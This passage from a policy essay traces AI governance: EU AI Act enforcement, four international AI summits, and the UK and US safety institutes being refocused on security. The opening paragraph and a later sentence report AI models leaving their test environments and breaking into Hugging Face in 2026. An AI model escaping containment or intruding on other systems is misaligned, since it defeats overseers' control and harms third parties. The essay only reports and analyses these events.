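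The powers took effect just after a serious incident. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman told the developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the EU could recall a model, the strongest measure in the act, according to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

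By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That month The Future Society, Pour Demain and others, joined by Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every power in the AI Act and complained that its most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

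The AI Office needs staff to check those declarations. In a closing statement published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chairs recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They also asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. That would keep the office's workload manageable, and would also make it harder to add discrimination back to the list of covered risks.

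Both communities now have official positions around the AI Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, chairs the act's Scientific Panel, and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society is vice-chair. In November the Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe and a businesswoman from a Portuguese AI company as its co-chairs. The panel has more power than the forum because it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, while the forum can only advise.

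### Four summits, four agendas

Governments have also used international summits to decide whose problem AI is. The host sets the agenda, which has changed each time.

| Summit | Main subjects | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety promises by 16 companies and plans for a network of safety institutes |
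| Paris, February 2025 | Work, public-interest AI, the environment and innovation | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without American or British support |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI |

Britain focused the international summit at Bletchley on the safety community's concerns. Governments also backed a scientific report on AI risk, which Bengio chaired. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it left out the people AI was already affecting. Fifteen months later, Dario Amodei also called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", because he thought governments had paid too little attention to the dangers of advanced AI.

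The Paris summit was friendlier to the ethics and open-source communities, and its final statement called for AI to be open and ethical as well as safe. But these gains had little practical effect, because a summit has no permanent staff and the next host can choose another subject. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the statement neglected national security. Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

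After AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, Finland and Norway led 20 other countries in proposing an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU backed them despite American opposition (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### How safety institutes became security institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Unlike a summit, an institute has employees, computers and access to models before release, so the competing communities have more to gain from influencing it. The British government said at the launch that its institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

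Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He announced the change at a security conference in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on "bias or freedom of speech". It would work with a defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

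Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate. The launch announcement supports eWeek's claim about the mandate, but Hogarth may well be right about the work, since most of it had concerned dangerous abilities. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely echoed Vance's. The timing makes American influence plausible but doesn't prove it.

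Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that his department handled bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This was nominally another division of labour, but the competition had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, while the task force that became the institute had started with £100 million. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

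The UK institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept most of the safety community's work. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle cited Bengio's report on the possibility of danger coming "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Kyle also promised in his statement that models would be tested whether "open or closed", so the open-source community got neither an exemption nor a special restriction.

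The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its new tasks. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and check rival countries' models for backdoors. It would work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, serve as industry's main contact in government, and help resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Neither discrimination nor loss of control is on the list.

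Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was closer on what the staff would do, since CAISI later tested Chinese models for the kind of hacking ability that safety researchers also measure. But the choice of Chinese models fits the shift toward competition that Carvao described, so Carvao was closer on whom the tests would serve.

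Security specialists gained most from both changes, and they are in effect a fourth community claiming authority over AI risk. They see the danger as a hostile state, a terrorist or a criminal with a better tool. They would respond by guarding models against theft, testing what the models could do for an attacker, and keeping the most sensitive findings secret. This is another case of Abbott's argument by reduction, because it presents AI as a new version of a threat that security agencies already handle. Security specialists also had advantages that the other three communities lacked, including budgets, classified intelligence and a mandate that politicians of every party accept.

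Their diagnosis overlaps with the safety community's on weapons and hacking, which made the two groups natural partners after 2023. It applies less well when the danger is a company's model escaping control or a government's own use of AI. On the day Kyle renamed the British institute, his department also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, which gave the government an interest in the success of a company whose models the institute tests. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that putting frontier models into defence systems is itself a security risk, because the models have weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

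Security specialists have gained less influence in Brussels. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes. The AI Office therefore has to justify its work as protection of the public and the single market. It also has to consider fundamental rights, which the British and American institutes no longer do.
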